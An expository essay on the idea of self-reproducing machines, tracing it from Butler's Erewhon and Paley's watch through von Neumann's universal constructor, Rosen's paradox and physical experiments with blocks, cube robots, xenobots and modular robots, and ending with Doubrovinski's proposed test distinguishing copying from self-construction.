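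*Babbage Meets Darwin* calls this idea collective reproduction. It is the most original of Butler's replies, and its principle is right. If a lathe could make only round parts, a planer only flat ones and a drill only holes, none of them could make all its own parts, but together they might make every part of a second lathe, planer and drill. If they could also assemble the parts, the group would reproduce even though no machine in it could do so alone.

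The comparison with a city is less successful. Butler's author says that every member of the society "was bred truly after its kind". This is true of a city, where people's parents are people, but not of an engine, because the machine that bores a cylinder is not itself a cylinder.

Cities also mostly renew themselves rather than reproduce. For centuries, new Londoners have replaced those who died, without founding a second London. An industry that replaces its worn-out engines is doing the same, which is closer to self-repair than to reproduction. To reproduce as a society, the industry would have to set up another industry like itself.

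It is also hard to decide how much the society contains. A single engine does not reproduce. A machine shop can make many of its own parts, but it depends on others for iron, coal and drawings. If the society also includes the mines, foundries, railways and engineers, it can probably make everything it needs, but it is then Britain's industrial economy, including the population. Butler never says where the boundary lies, and later writers had to choose one before they could test whether a particular machine reproduces.

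### The argument from speed

Butler's author is less alarmed by the machines of his own day than by how fast they are changing. He says the human body took many millions of years to reach its present form and never advanced nearly as quickly as machines are advancing now. He expects reproduction to follow feeding, and he wonders how much simpler the machines' reproductive system may become in twenty thousand years, or a hundred thousand. Later in the *Erewhon* treatise, he asks readers to imagine the progress that would accumulate over a hundred thousand years.

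Machines were advancing quickly, but Butler's evidence for this has little to do with reproduction. In 1863 he had compared the lever with the machinery of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century with the watch. Ships had grown and timepieces had shrunk, but a watch is no closer than a medieval clock to making another watch. Relevant evidence would show humans doing a smaller share of the work of making machines. Machine tools had taken over much of the cutting and shaping, but Butler gives no figures for this and does not separate it from progress in general.

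A trend can also stop. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was by far the largest ship in the world, and nobody launched a longer one until 1899. A reader in 1863 who expected ships to keep growing as they had up to the *Great Eastern* would have been wrong about the next 36 years.

Machines may also have changed faster than animals only because people were improving them. Butler wrote in *Darwin Among the Machines* that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, and that human selection acts more promptly. If so, the comparison shows that inventors work faster than natural selection, but not how fast machines would change if they reproduced without inventors. They might change as slowly as animals do.

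The best part of the argument is its explanation of why the trend should continue. Butler's author says that people put enormous labour into making machines "breed" better because they believe it is in their interest. Anyone who neglects good machines or keeps using bad ones falls behind competitors. Manufacturers therefore have a lasting reason to make machines more cheaply, often by using less human work. But for the same reason, they should keep using people for any step that a person can do for less than a machine would cost.

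The argument from speed suggests that machines would do more and more of the work of making machines, but it cannot show that they would ever do all of it. It is still useful against the critics in *Erewhon* who said that machines seemed unlikely ever to have a reproductive system, because when machines are changing quickly, their inability to do something now is weak evidence that they never will.

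### Whether Butler meant it

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* read the chapters on machines as an attack on Darwin, assuming that Butler applied evolution to machines to make the theory look ridiculous. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, writing that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He denied it again in a letter to Darwin of 30 May 1872, soon after visiting Darwin's home, in which he said that the new preface cleared him of having intended any "villainy by the machines".

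Butler had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Darwin, so these denials alone might not settle the matter. His 1862 dialogue is better evidence, because it defends the theory enthusiastically and he published it anonymously in a colonial newspaper, where he could hardly have expected it to win him Darwin's favour. He did not turn against Darwin until the 1870s.

His fullest explanation is in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, where he called the idea that machines would supplant people an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first developed it "for mere fun", then put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd claim plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christian revelation by drawing parallels with the natural world. He had not said this openly because the novel was already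 as unorthodox as he dared to make it, and because he thought the chapters more amusing without an explanation. In the preface he only hinted at it, calling the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

Kerrigan accepts that Butler began in play but thinks he was also seriously exploring a hypothesis. On this reading, the version in *Erewhon* mocks the self-satisfied rhetoric of people in authority and the treatise's wild conclusions, but not its method. Kerrigan's evidence is that a rival author in the novel uses the same sort of analogy to reach a much milder view, that machines are extra limbs for their owners. Butler had first tried out this view in an 1865 article, "Lucubratio Ebria". But Butler's own explanation to Darwin was about method, and there is good reason to distrust such analogies if two authors can use them to reach opposite conclusions.

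Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, takes the chapters as serious philosophy. He doubts Butler's 1872 disclaimers because satire is a poor choice for a writer who expects readers to miss the point. He relies on Butler's 1887 statement that everything else he had written on biology developed from the chapter on machines. In Allen's view, Butler was denying any sharp line between living and lifeless things.

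Butler's 1887 statement is good evidence that he came to value the idea, but weaker evidence of what he meant in 1872. By 1887 he had spent a decade defending his own theory of evolution, in which heredity is a form of memory, and he wanted biologists to take it seriously. He also conceded that he had not fully known what point he was making when he wrote the chapter.

These accounts are compatible if Butler's attitude changed, as his own statements suggest. He started with a joke, used it as satire and later found in it a question about life and mechanism that he cared about. This interest did not extend to everything in the treatise. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he called only the theory of heredity "quite sound", and traced it to his article on machines as limbs. He did not say the same of the claim that machines reproduce.

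## How a machine can contain the plan of itself

Butler's steam engines needed people partly because the plan of each engine was in an engineer's drawings. In *Natural Theology* (1802), seventy years before *Erewhon*, Paley had imagined a machine that could make another like itself without an engineer.

### Paley's watch

Paley wanted to prove that living things have a designer. In his first chapter, someone crossing a heath finds a watch, sees that its parts work together to tell the time, and concludes that somebody designed it. In the second chapter, the finder discovers that the watch contains equipment for making other watches like itself, "a mould for instance", or a set of lathes, files and other tools.

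Paley argued that a watch produced by an earlier watch would still need a designer, because producing a thing is different from working out how its parts should serve a purpose. A stream grinds corn at a mill, but nobody would say that the stream built the mill. In the same way, the parent watch only drives machinery that somebody else arranged.

Paley argued that adding more ancestors does not explain a watch's design, even if the series of watches never had a beginning. An infinite chain can no more hold itself up than a chain of ten links can. In his view, whoever designed the first watch in effect made all its descendants too, using tools inside the watch instead of tools on a bench.

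This is a good argument about exact copies, since copying passes a design on without explaining where it came from. Fontenelle thought that anything able to reproduce must be far above a machine, but Paley could conceive of a watch that reproduced and still called it a machine. He even granted that tracing the watch's ancestors back would help explain its design if the difficulty shrank at every step. *Animals and Machines* points out that this brought him close to imagining a line of watches that improved by small changes.

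### Why a mould is not enough

Paley did not explain how the mould would work. A mould has a hollow about the size of the thing it casts, so a mould that fits inside a watch is too small to cast a whole watch. Even if the new watch could start small and grow, it would need a mould of its own. The hollow would therefore have to be shaped like a watch with a mould inside it, that inner mould would need the same kind of hollow, and so on without end.

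Taylor and Dorin also find it unclear how a machine could contain a mould of itself. In their *Afterword*, they suggest a group of machines with moulds for different parts, in which one or more machines assemble the castings. This solves the problem of size, because a mould for a wheel can be much smaller than a watch. But the next generation needs moulds as well as wheels, and if every mould must be cast from another mould, the series of moulds is again endless.

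Foundry workers can press a finished wheel into damp sand to make a new mould, which can then be used to cast more wheels. This works for single parts, but a mould records only a shape. The watch would still need a record of where each wheel goes and in what order to fit them. Paley's lathes and files could cut many shapes, but something has to specify which ones.

A written plan could hold all this information, but it leads to the same regress. If the machine needs its plan to reproduce, its offspring must have the plan too. A complete plan would then include a plan of the plan.

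Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, calculated the size of such a plan for a machine laid out on a grid of squares. The plan, also written on squares, lists the contents of every square in a rectangle that covers the machine, with punctuation between the entries. Describing a rectangle of *n* squares takes at least 2*n* + 12 squares, so a machine of 10,000 squares needs a plan of at least 20,012. If the plan counts as part of the machine, there are at least 30,012 squares to describe, and that requires a plan of at least 60,036. A plan written this way is always larger than what it describes, so it cannot describe a machine that contains it.

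Shorthand can make a plan much shorter than the thing it describes. Von Neumann's solution amounts to an extreme kind of shorthand, in which the plan leaves out any description of itself because the machine copies the plan.

### Three machines and a tape

Von Neumann presented the solution in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, in a lecture published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from the English mathematician Alan Turing's proof, about twelve years earlier, that a single computing machine can do the work of any other if given a description of it. Turing's machines only wrote marks on tape, but von Neumann wanted machines that built other machines.

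Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. The 1966 book, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed after his death, reconstructs eight of these kinds from the notes and memories of people who heard him speak in June 1948. Four of the eight handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. The machine identifies a part by touching and testing it. For instance, it can tell a girder from a signal-handling part because a girder does not pass on a signal.

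The parts can also make a tape. A zigzag chain of girders has a place for a side girder at each joint, where a side girder means 1 and a gap means 0. Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the tape that describes a machine X. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he combined three machines:

- The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X from loose parts. It uses up the tape as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns one φ(X) into two.
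- The controller, C, runs B and then A. It then ties the finished X to the remaining tape and cuts them loose.

These three machines work for any X within their range, so X can be the combined machine A + B + C. The table shows what happens when this combined machine starts with a description of itself.

| Step | What happens | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | A + B + C with one φ(A + B + C) |
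| 1 | B copies the description | A + B + C with two descriptions |
| 2 | A follows one description and uses it up | Two machines, A + B + C, and one description |
| 3 | C ties the description to the new machine and cuts them loose | The old machine without a description, and the new machine with one |

The offspring is now what its parent was at the start, and it can begin the same process. The parent has given away its only tape and cannot reproduce again, so only one machine can reproduce at any time. Burks adds that B could make three copies instead of two, which would leave parent and offspring with one each. The 1948 version avoids the problem because reading the tape does not destroy it. A builds first, B then makes one copy for the offspring, and the parent keeps the original.

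Von Neumann argued that giving C a description that includes C is not cheating, because he had defined all three machines before choosing X, and their definitions do not depend on that choice. An engineer could build A + B + C, then write a description of the finished machine and attach it. The description covers the machine but not the tape it is written on, so it does not have to contain itself.

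### What goes wrong without the copier

Suppose the constructor, A, has a tape containing only a description of itself, φ(A). It builds another A, correct in every part, but the new machine has no tape and so cannot reproduce.

A longer tape only delays this problem. If the first machine has φ(A + φ(A)), it builds an A that carries φ(A). This second machine can build a third, but the third has no tape, so it can't build anything. Each extra layer of description adds one more generation and, in von Neumann's grid, more than doubles the tape's length.

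The copier alone cannot reproduce itself either, because it makes only tapes, not machines. The controller cannot build or copy anything. A, B and C can reproduce together, though none of them can alone. Butler's author had said something similar about an industry of specialised machines, but in von Neumann's design the plan is part of what the group passes on.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, identify using the description twice as the key to avoiding the paradox. The machine follows the description once to build the offspring's body, and copies it once, without following it, to give the offspring a plan. The copier does not need to interpret the description, just as a photocopier does not need to interpret a recipe.

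The same trick works with words. Here is a sentence that reproduces itself when someone obeys it:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The words outside the quotation marks correspond to the machine, and the words inside correspond to its description. Anyone who obeys the sentence prints the quoted words once without the marks, which makes a new instruction, and once with them, which gives the new instruction something to work on. A simpler sentence, *Print the following: "Print the following:"*, fails in the same way as the constructor without a copier, because its output is the instruction *Print the following:* with nothing after it.

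Programmers call a program that prints its own text a *quine*, after the American philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name *s*. The second line uses that text both as a pattern and as the material that fills it. In the pattern, `%r` inserts the stored text in quotation marks, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` produces a single percent sign. The output is the same two lines.

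A quine copies much less than von Neumann's machine does. It prints its own text but does not make another computer to run it, whereas von Neumann's machine also copies the machinery that reads its tape.

Living cells also use their description twice. In Freitas and Merkle's comparison, the constructor corresponds to the ribosomes, which build proteins by following genetic instructions, and the copier corresponds to the enzymes that duplicate DNA. Von Neumann compared his tape to a gene in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. His tape describes the whole machine, though, and he thought a gene probably gives only general cues.

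### Why not copy the machine directly?

A machine shop could copy a watch without a plan by taking it apart and measuring the pieces. Von Neumann considered a machine that would examine an object, list its parts and how they connect, and build another. Someone could then have the machine examine and copy itself.

Von Neumann had two reasons for having the machine copy a tape rather than inspect its own parts. In 1949 he said that a tape is easier to copy because it is a single line, whereas a machine's parts connect in every direction, which makes it hard to keep track of which ones have already been listed. A few years later he gave what Burks considers the more fundamental reason. To inspect a working part, the copier has to send it a signal and see how it responds, and the response may set off other parts. The machine would then change while the copier was examining it, but a tape would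 not.

Von Neumann also suspected that copying a machine without a description would lead to a logical paradox, but he did not prove it. His argument about disturbance does not apply to every machine. For example, a clockmaker can let a watch run down before opening it, so that measuring one wheel does not set the others turning. The tape is a good way for a machine to carry its plan, but von Neumann did not show that it is the only way.

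### How universal the constructor must be

A, B and C together form what von Neumann called a universal constructor, which builds any machine in its range when given that machine's description. A constructor described as universal is not automatically one of the machines it can construct. For example, a constructor that can build any machine out of steel parts, but needs a rubber belt to run, is universal for steel machines and still cannot build itself. Freitas and Merkle report a warning of this kind from Barry McMullin, who studies self-reproducing automata.

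In McMullin's view, universality is also far more than self-reproduction requires, since a machine that could build only itself would still reproduce. Von Neumann wanted universality so that his machines could do other work too. If the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any other machine the constructor can build, then the offspring includes D as well. The universal constructor is therefore one ambitious way to achieve self-reproduction, and a failure to build it would not show that simpler machines cannot reproduce.

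### The 29-state version

The floating parts made the idea easy to picture, but von Neumann never wrote out exact rules for how they move, meet and join. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, thought that such rules would be hard to write and would add little. The model was too far from real chemistry and mechanics to explain either, and it distracted from questions about organisation. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann turned to a cellular automaton, an endless grid of squares where every square follows the same rule.

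Time on the grid passes in steps. At each step, every square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its own state and the states of the four squares that share a side with it. The states are as follows:

- One state is blank.
- Sixteen states are arrows, which carry signals like wires. An arrow can point in any of four directions, can be of the ordinary or the special kind, and can be idle or carrying a pulse.
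- Four states belong to junctions, which combine signals or split them.
- Eight are temporary states, which a blank square passes through as it turns into an arrow or a junction.

Pulses carry information, but the right sequence of them can also turn a blank square into an arrow or a junction, and other pulses can make it blank again. A machine on the grid reads a tape made of squares, extends an arm into an empty area and builds the offspring there one square at a time. It builds each square idle, because a half-finished machine that started running could wreck the rest of the work. Once the offspring and its tape are complete, the parent sends a single pulse to start the offspring. To reproduce more than once, the parent has to choose a new site each time, or it will try to build the second offspring on top of the first.

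Von Neumann started writing out this design in the autumn of 1952 and worked on it for about a year. The manuscript he left when he died in 1957 contained errors, and the mechanism that handles the tape was not quite finished. Burks showed how to correct the errors and complete the machine.

*From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, cites a 1955 estimate by the mathematician John Kemeny that the complete machine and its tape would need about 200,000 squares. Simulating one reproduction would take at least twice as many, far beyond the computers of the time. The first working version, by Umberto Pesavento, appeared in 1995 and included some simplifications.

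The grid also makes reproduction easier because any blank square can become any component as soon as the right pulses arrive. The machine never has to find or move materials or, in the terms used for Kant's tree, assimilate anything. The 29-state machine completely solves the problem of the plan, but it does not address how a machine would obtain its materials.

### Rosen's paradox

In 1959, eight years after von Neumann's outline was published, the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen suggested that the idea of a self-reproducing automaton is inconsistent. Löfgren (1968) sets out this claim and answers it in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*.

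Rosen treats a machine as a function, which in mathematics is a set of pairs, each made up of an input and its output. If a machine *f* produces itself from some input *a*, then one of the pairs in *f* is (*a*, *f*), so *f* contains a pair that contains *f*. Anyone who tried to write out the whole set would have to write it out again within itself, which is the regress of the plan in mathematical form.

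Löfgren had two answers. The first is that a set of this kind is unusual but not contradictory. Many versions of set theory include an axiom that forbids a set from containing itself, directly or through a chain of other sets, so Rosen's function cannot exist in them. But the other standard axioms do not imply this one, and Löfgren described a theory to which such self-containing objects can be added without creating a new contradiction.

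Löfgren's other answer is more useful to engineers. Rosen was talking about complete self-reproduction, in which nothing comes from outside, whereas cells and von Neumann's machines start with parts that already exist. Löfgren wrote that this second, ordinary kind raises no logical difficulty. He pointed to a theorem by the American logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that every general-purpose programming language has programs that can use their own text.

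A machine is different from the complete list of what it does. Von Neumann's machine outputs a finite body and a finite tape, not a list of all its inputs and outputs, and the body then behaves as its parent did. Likewise, the Python program prints two lines of text, not the mathematical function they compute. If Rosen's reasoning applied to ordinary copying, that program could not exist either.

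In an earlier reply to Rosen, in 1966, S. G. Guttman suggested that the paradox disappears if the offspring differs even slightly from its parent, but Löfgren showed that a small difference may not be enough. If the offspring can do everything its parent could and a little more, its set of input–output pairs includes the parent's pair for producing that offspring, so the set still contains itself. The paradox comes from treating the machine as its own input–output function.

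### What the design takes for granted

A more practical complaint is that von Neumann took the hard parts of the problem for granted. His machine finds ready-made muscles, welders and signal-handling components floating around it. He admitted in 1949 that his approach had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that this was perhaps the more important half.

Von Neumann also had to decide which parts to take as given. If the parts are as complicated as whole organisms, he argued, there is nothing left to explain. If they are single atoms, the theorist gets stuck on physics before getting to reproduction. He thought choosing parts between these extremes was a matter of common sense and that no strict rule could settle it.

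How impressive a self-reproducing machine looks depends heavily on how much its basic parts can already do. In *Simple Self-Reproducing Universal Automata*, Arbib (1966) gave each square of a grid the ability to run a small program of up to 20 instructions. This made the whole self-reproducing machine simple to program, because most of the complexity had moved from the machine into the squares.

Von Neumann also left out energy, though he planned to deal with it later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts. The machine does not repair itself either, and *From Idea to Reality* notes that outside damage could easily disable it. His 1952 methods for getting reliable results from unreliable parts might have helped, but he did not build them into this design.

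He also did not explain where the first machine would come from. He called it "a miracle of the first magnitude" that organisms exist at all, and said that reproduction explains only why there are many of them once there is one. He agreed with Paley that copying does not account for the original.

None of these gaps brings back the regress. A machine that mined its own ore, generated its own power and repaired its own damage could still pass on its plan by following it once and copying it once. In von Neumann's scheme, the extra equipment could be the additional machine D, which would require a longer tape but no change to A, B or C. This would work only if someone could design the equipment and the constructor could build it from the available parts.

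## Fission, budding and assembly

Von Neumann's machine builds its offspring from loose parts in an empty space beside it. Organisms rarely reproduce this way. A bacterium splits in two, and a yeast cell grows a smaller cell on its side that later detaches. Tufts Now's *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021) lists two other natural methods, breaking into fragments and releasing spores. The method determines what happens to the parent's body and what the offspring starts with.

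### Where the old material goes

Machines could reproduce in three main ways:

- In *fission*, one body divides, and each of the resulting bodies gets some of its old material.
- In *budding*, the offspring forms on the parent from new material and then separates, leaving the parent whole.
- In *assembly*, one or more machines build the offspring as a separate object from parts.

Zhang and colleagues, whose robots keep their own modules when they reproduce, use an index to measure how far old and new material mix. Suppose a robot of *n* modules takes in *n* new ones and then separates into two robots of *n* modules each. The index is

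σ = (old modules in the parent + new modules in the offspring) / 2*n*

The index is the share of modules that stay on their own side, meaning old modules in the parent and new ones in the offspring. In the team's five-module robot, the parent keeps all five old modules and the offspring gets all five new ones, so the index is 1. If the parent gave two old modules to the offspring and took two new ones in their place, six of the ten modules would be on their own side, and the index would be 0.6.

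When a cell copies its DNA, the two strands of the double helix separate and each gets a new partner, so both resulting helices have one old strand and one new one. Counting strands as modules, the index is 2/4, or 0.5, and the material does not distinguish parent from offspring. A robot that replaced all its modules one by one and built its offspring from the discarded ones would score 0.

The difference matters when parts wear out, because budding leaves all the worn parts in the parent and gives the offspring new ones. With an index of 0.6, the five-module offspring would start with two used modules.

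Budding and assembly can both score 1, so the index does not separate them. They differ in whether the offspring is attached to the parent while it forms. The index also does not show whether the parent or something else makes the copy. A photocopied page also scores 1, because the original keeps all its paper and ink and the copy is made entirely of new paper and ink.

### Wooden blocks and model trains

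The British geneticist Lionel Penrose wanted to know how simple a self-reproducing object could be, because he thought the earliest life might have reproduced in a very simple way. In 1958 he defined a structure as self-reproducing if, in a suitable environment, it causes two or more new structures of the same shape and size to form. He also required that such structures never appear unless one is already there, as with living things.

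*From Idea to Reality* describes his first design, published in 1957. The design used two kinds of wooden block, A and B, in a channel too low for them to pass each other. When someone shook the channel, loose blocks collided but never hooked together. If the channel contained an A and a B already hooked together, this seed pair tilted the blocks that bumped into it, so that they hooked together too.

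The blocks could link in two ways, A-B or B-A, and each seed produced only pairs of its own type, so the offspring inherited the seed's form. Penrose had designed the blocks' shapes very carefully, but they were pieces of wood with no motors or instructions, and the energy came from the shaking.

Penrose later built longer chains that copied themselves somewhat as DNA does. These needed more complicated blocks, with guides, hooks and release mechanisms. When a genetics congress in Montreal showed a film of his models in 1958, the *Montreal Gazette* called the implications "tremendous—and a little terrifying".

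In the same year Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, published a very different design that used a model railway. Two kinds of self-propelled car circulated on an oval track with sidings. The A cars carried instructions in a mechanism inspired by punched cards. The B cars could detect passing cars and switch the track to send them onto a siding. Jacobson put an A car and a B car together on one siding as the seed. The two cars signalled to each other, picked out another A and another B as these came past, and diverted them onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair.

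Both designs are forms of assembly, and in both the parent keeps all its own material. Jacobson's trains did more of the copying themselves than Penrose's blocks, because they selected the parts they needed and moved them into place. But their parts were much more complicated. Jacobson acknowledged this, writing that living beings are "complex assemblies of simple parts" whereas his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts". He suggested rating such models for elegance, with higher marks for simpler parts and a simpler environment, and Penrose's blocks would score much higher than the trains on that scale.

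Jacobson's seed also passed no plan to its offspring, because every loose A car already carried the instructions. He described a version that would copy the instructions during reproduction but never built it.

### Robots made of cubes

Later robots also received parts that already contained the plan. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes a Lego robot, built by Suthakorn and colleagues, that followed lines on the floor to four ready-made subsystems and assembled them into a working copy of itself. The copy's controller already held the same program as the original's.

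Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues (2005), at Cornell University, made robots out of identical cubes about 10 centimetres across. Each cube is cut in half along a diagonal, and a motor swivels one half against the other, so a tower of cubes can bend. Electromagnets on the faces pick up other cubes and let them go. Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), explains how a tower of four cubes made another:

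1. The tower bent over and set its top cube on the table as the base of the new tower.
2. The remaining three cubes picked up new cubes from feeding stations and stacked them on the base.
3. The new tower soon became too tall for its parent to reach the top, so it bent over to help with its own construction.

The process ended with two towers of four cubes each. According to Assembly Magazine, it took two and a half minutes, and a small computer in each cube ran a schedule of movements triggered by time and contact. Nobody steered the robots, but people had to refill the two feeding stations, and the table supplied the power.

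This process mixes fission with assembly, because the parent gives one of its own cubes to the offspring. If they exchange no other cubes, the parent ends up with three old cubes and one new one, and the offspring with one old cube and three new ones. The index is then 6/8, or 0.75.

Each supplied cube had its own motor, magnets and computer, along with the complete program for replication. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), a report on the team's later work, says that a cube weighed 625 grams and suggests that reproduction may be easier for machines made of many simple, identical units. It points out that organisms build themselves from enormous numbers of amino acids of only 20 types. The Cornell robot had only one type of part, but it needed just four of them, and a cube with a motor and a computer is not a simple unit.

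### Clusters of frog cells

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) worked with living material instead. They made xenobots, small clusters of frog embryo cells that swim by beating tiny hairs called cilia. When the team put xenobots in a dish with loose cells, the xenobots pushed some of the cells into piles. Over the next few days, the cells in a pile stuck together and grew cilia. ScienceAlert reports that a pile of about 50 cells was enough to become a new swimming cluster, which could then make piles of its own.

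This is a form of assembly, since the parent keeps its cells and the offspring forms separately, out of new cells. According to Tufts Now, no other animal or plant reproduces this way, although some molecules do.

Under the first conditions the team tried, the process typically lasted one or two generations, each slightly smaller than the last, Douglas Blackiston told IEEE EMBS. An AI search then produced a design for a C-shaped parent with a mouth that gathers cells. When Blackiston built such parents, the line reached great-great-grandchildren, according to the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*. The offspring did not inherit the C shape, because a pile of loose cells forms a ball.

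These experiments used by far the most complicated parts. Each loose cell contained a complete frog genome and could stick to its neighbours and grow cilia without instructions from the parent, which only had to sweep the cells together.

Some developmental biologists object that the clusters are animal caps, a familiar piece of the early frog embryo, and so are neither robots nor engineered. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston grants that this view has merit but considers it too narrow. If the critics are right, the experiment is still evidence about this way of reproducing, but not about whether machines can reproduce this way.

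### Budding by remote control

The robots that Zhang and colleagues described in 2026 come closest to budding. Each module consists of two triangular segments joined by two motorised hinges, and contains a battery and a small computer. Magnets at both ends let it attach to other modules. The team used this design to make a three-module robot called a trilobite and a five-module robot called a seal.

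An operator watched the parent seal and sent it commands to step forward or turn left or right. It walked to five scattered modules one by one, and each stuck to it on contact. The new modules lay flat, then folded into a second seal while still attached to the parent. A stored sequence of movements pulled the two seals apart, and the offspring made several turns on command.

Just before the separation, the robot was a single body of ten modules about to divide into two equal halves. The division counts as budding under the index, although it looks like fission, because no module changed sides. The team also noted that a flat set of modules can have exactly the same connections as a finished seal, so matching connections are not enough to show that a robot has produced a copy. The joints must also be in the right positions.

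The process succeeded once with each body shape, which shows that the modules can mechanically complete it but not how often they would. The operator judged by eye whether modules had joined, and the team did not test whether either offspring could reproduce.

The seals needed less from their surroundings than the Cornell cubes did. They carried their own batteries and collected modules scattered around them, while the cubes needed a powered table and fixed feeding stations. But the seals needed much more help from a person, who made every decision about where they went. The parts of both machines were about equally complicated, since every module had motors, magnets and a computer.

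Releasing the offspring can be a problem in itself. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* describes robots that crawl like inchworms over a lattice and hold on to it magnetically. A robot assembled flat on the lattice would be stuck there, so the parent has to build it outwards from a gripper that can let go.

### Crystals, stains and photocopies

People supplied the parts in all these experiments, and often the energy, the plan or the steering as well. If the surroundings contribute enough, it is odd to say that the object reproduces itself. Freitas and Merkle give the extreme examples of a falling domino, which makes more falling dominoes if someone has stood them in a row, and a letter, which multiplies in a room full of photocopiers. A robot that only has to put a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot could also be said to have copied itself.

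Crystals and stains multiply without such carefully prepared surroundings. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) give the example of red dye spreading through water, which nobody would call a self-replicating organism.

Von Neumann excluded crystals by requiring that a self-reproducing machine also be able to pass on mutations. Burks wanted it to be a general-purpose computer as well, but the computer scientist Christopher Langton pointed out that nobody has shown that any natural organism meets this condition. Computing power does not guarantee non-trivial self-replication either, since Cotler and colleagues constructed a grid world that can carry out any computation but cannot support such replication. Their minimum condition for it is that a bounded pattern goes through at least two steps of change and produces any number of copies that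 go through the same steps, though they do not claim that this is sufficient.

There may be no line between things that replicate themselves and things that don't. Adams and Lipson (2009), in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, treat self-replication as a matter of degree. To measure it, they divide how much of a thing there will be if one is present at the start by how much there will be if none is, then take the logarithm. For a crystal, they would compare a strong solution containing a tiny seed crystal with the same solution without it. The result depends on the surroundings. For example, snowshoe hares replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and not at all in deep space.

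This is a useful measure of how much an object affects its own numbers. But Adams and Lipson deliberately ignore who controls the process, so they cannot use it to distinguish reproducing from being copied. People do all the copying of a printed page, for example, yet Freitas and Merkle report Adams's remark that a page with a $50 coupon on it may be a better replicator than a dull one, because people have more reason to copy it.

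The roboticist Gregory Chirikjian and his colleagues call a system "replicating" but not "self-replicating" if an outside agent partly or fully controls the process. By this rule, Zhang's seals replicate but do not self-replicate, because a person steered them. Adams and Lipson think the rule would also exclude the Cornell cubes, because people refilled the feeding stations, but would count them as self-replicating if the stations held a large enough supply. That is a strange result, since the robots would do the same things in both cases.

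### Doubrovinski's test

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, proposes to settle the matter by experiment. The idea is to change part of an object and see whether the change appears in its offspring. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed and wrote the definitions and proofs in this part of the paper, in response to Doubrovinski's requests. An object reproduces itself if it meets four conditions:

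1. It produces separate copies of itself without limit.
2. It has two parts, a code and a machine. The offspring inherit most changes to the code but not changes to the machine.
3. The code contains enough information to work out the machine.
4. If someone removes the machine, the code stops multiplying.

The second condition resembles a distinction from biology. A child can inherit a mutation in a parent's egg or sperm, but not a parent's broken leg.

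Watching an object reproduce is not enough to show that it meets this condition. Doubrovinski proves this with two imaginary systems. In one, the parent builds its offspring's machine by following the code, and in the other, it copies its own machine directly. The two systems produce identical family trees as long as nothing goes wrong. But if someone damages the parent's machine, the offspring are sound in the first system and have the same damage in the second.

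The paper proves that the test excludes two ways of spreading on a grid of squares. Under one rule, every active square activates its neighbours. The active region grows but never breaks up into separate copies, so it fails the first condition. Under the other rule, a square's next state depends on whether an odd or even number of its neighbours are active. Any pattern then multiplies, and at certain times the grid contains 4, 16 or 64 separate copies of it. Even a very complicated pattern would fail the fourth condition, because the rule does the copying and would go on copying the pattern's code after someone removed the pattern's machine.

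### Four cases

Von Neumann's automaton is the example Doubrovinski most wants to include. Its tape is the code, and the constructor, copier and controller are the machine. A change to the tape should appear in the offspring, but damage to the constructor should not. The tape does nothing by itself. Neither the constructor nor the copier qualifies on its own, which is the correct result.

Doubrovinski conjectures that the complete automaton passes but does not prove it. To prove it, someone would have to specify an exact design, then show that it keeps making exact copies forever without the offspring colliding. A simulation could not establish this, since it covers only a limited number of generations.

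The other three cases require some judgement, because Doubrovinski defined the test only for patterns on a grid. A crystal can multiply, because its broken pieces keep growing, but it seems to fail the fourth condition. All its parts do the same job, so if we call any one of them the machine and remove it, the rest still grows.

Penrose's blocks fail for a different reason. A seed pair passes on its order, A-B or B-A, but the same two blocks that carry this pattern also tilt the neighbouring blocks into place. The seed therefore has no separate machine to rebuild from a code. If someone filed down one of the seed's hooks, any offspring would still have sound hooks, but only because Penrose had made the loose blocks that way.

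This result counts against the test as a general definition of reproduction. Penrose's blocks do more than a page does when it is copied, since shaking never links them without a seed, and the seed determines which type of pair forms. The test is better understood as a test for reproduction from a description, the kind von Neumann designed. If the earliest living things reproduced more like Penrose's blocks, the test would exclude them too.

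Butler's steam engine fails because it contains no code. If its drawings count as part of it, the engine meets the second and third conditions but fails the fourth, because a clerk could still trace the drawings after the engine was scrapped. To meet the fourth, the machine would have to include everyone who could copy the drawings, and it would then no longer be just a machine.

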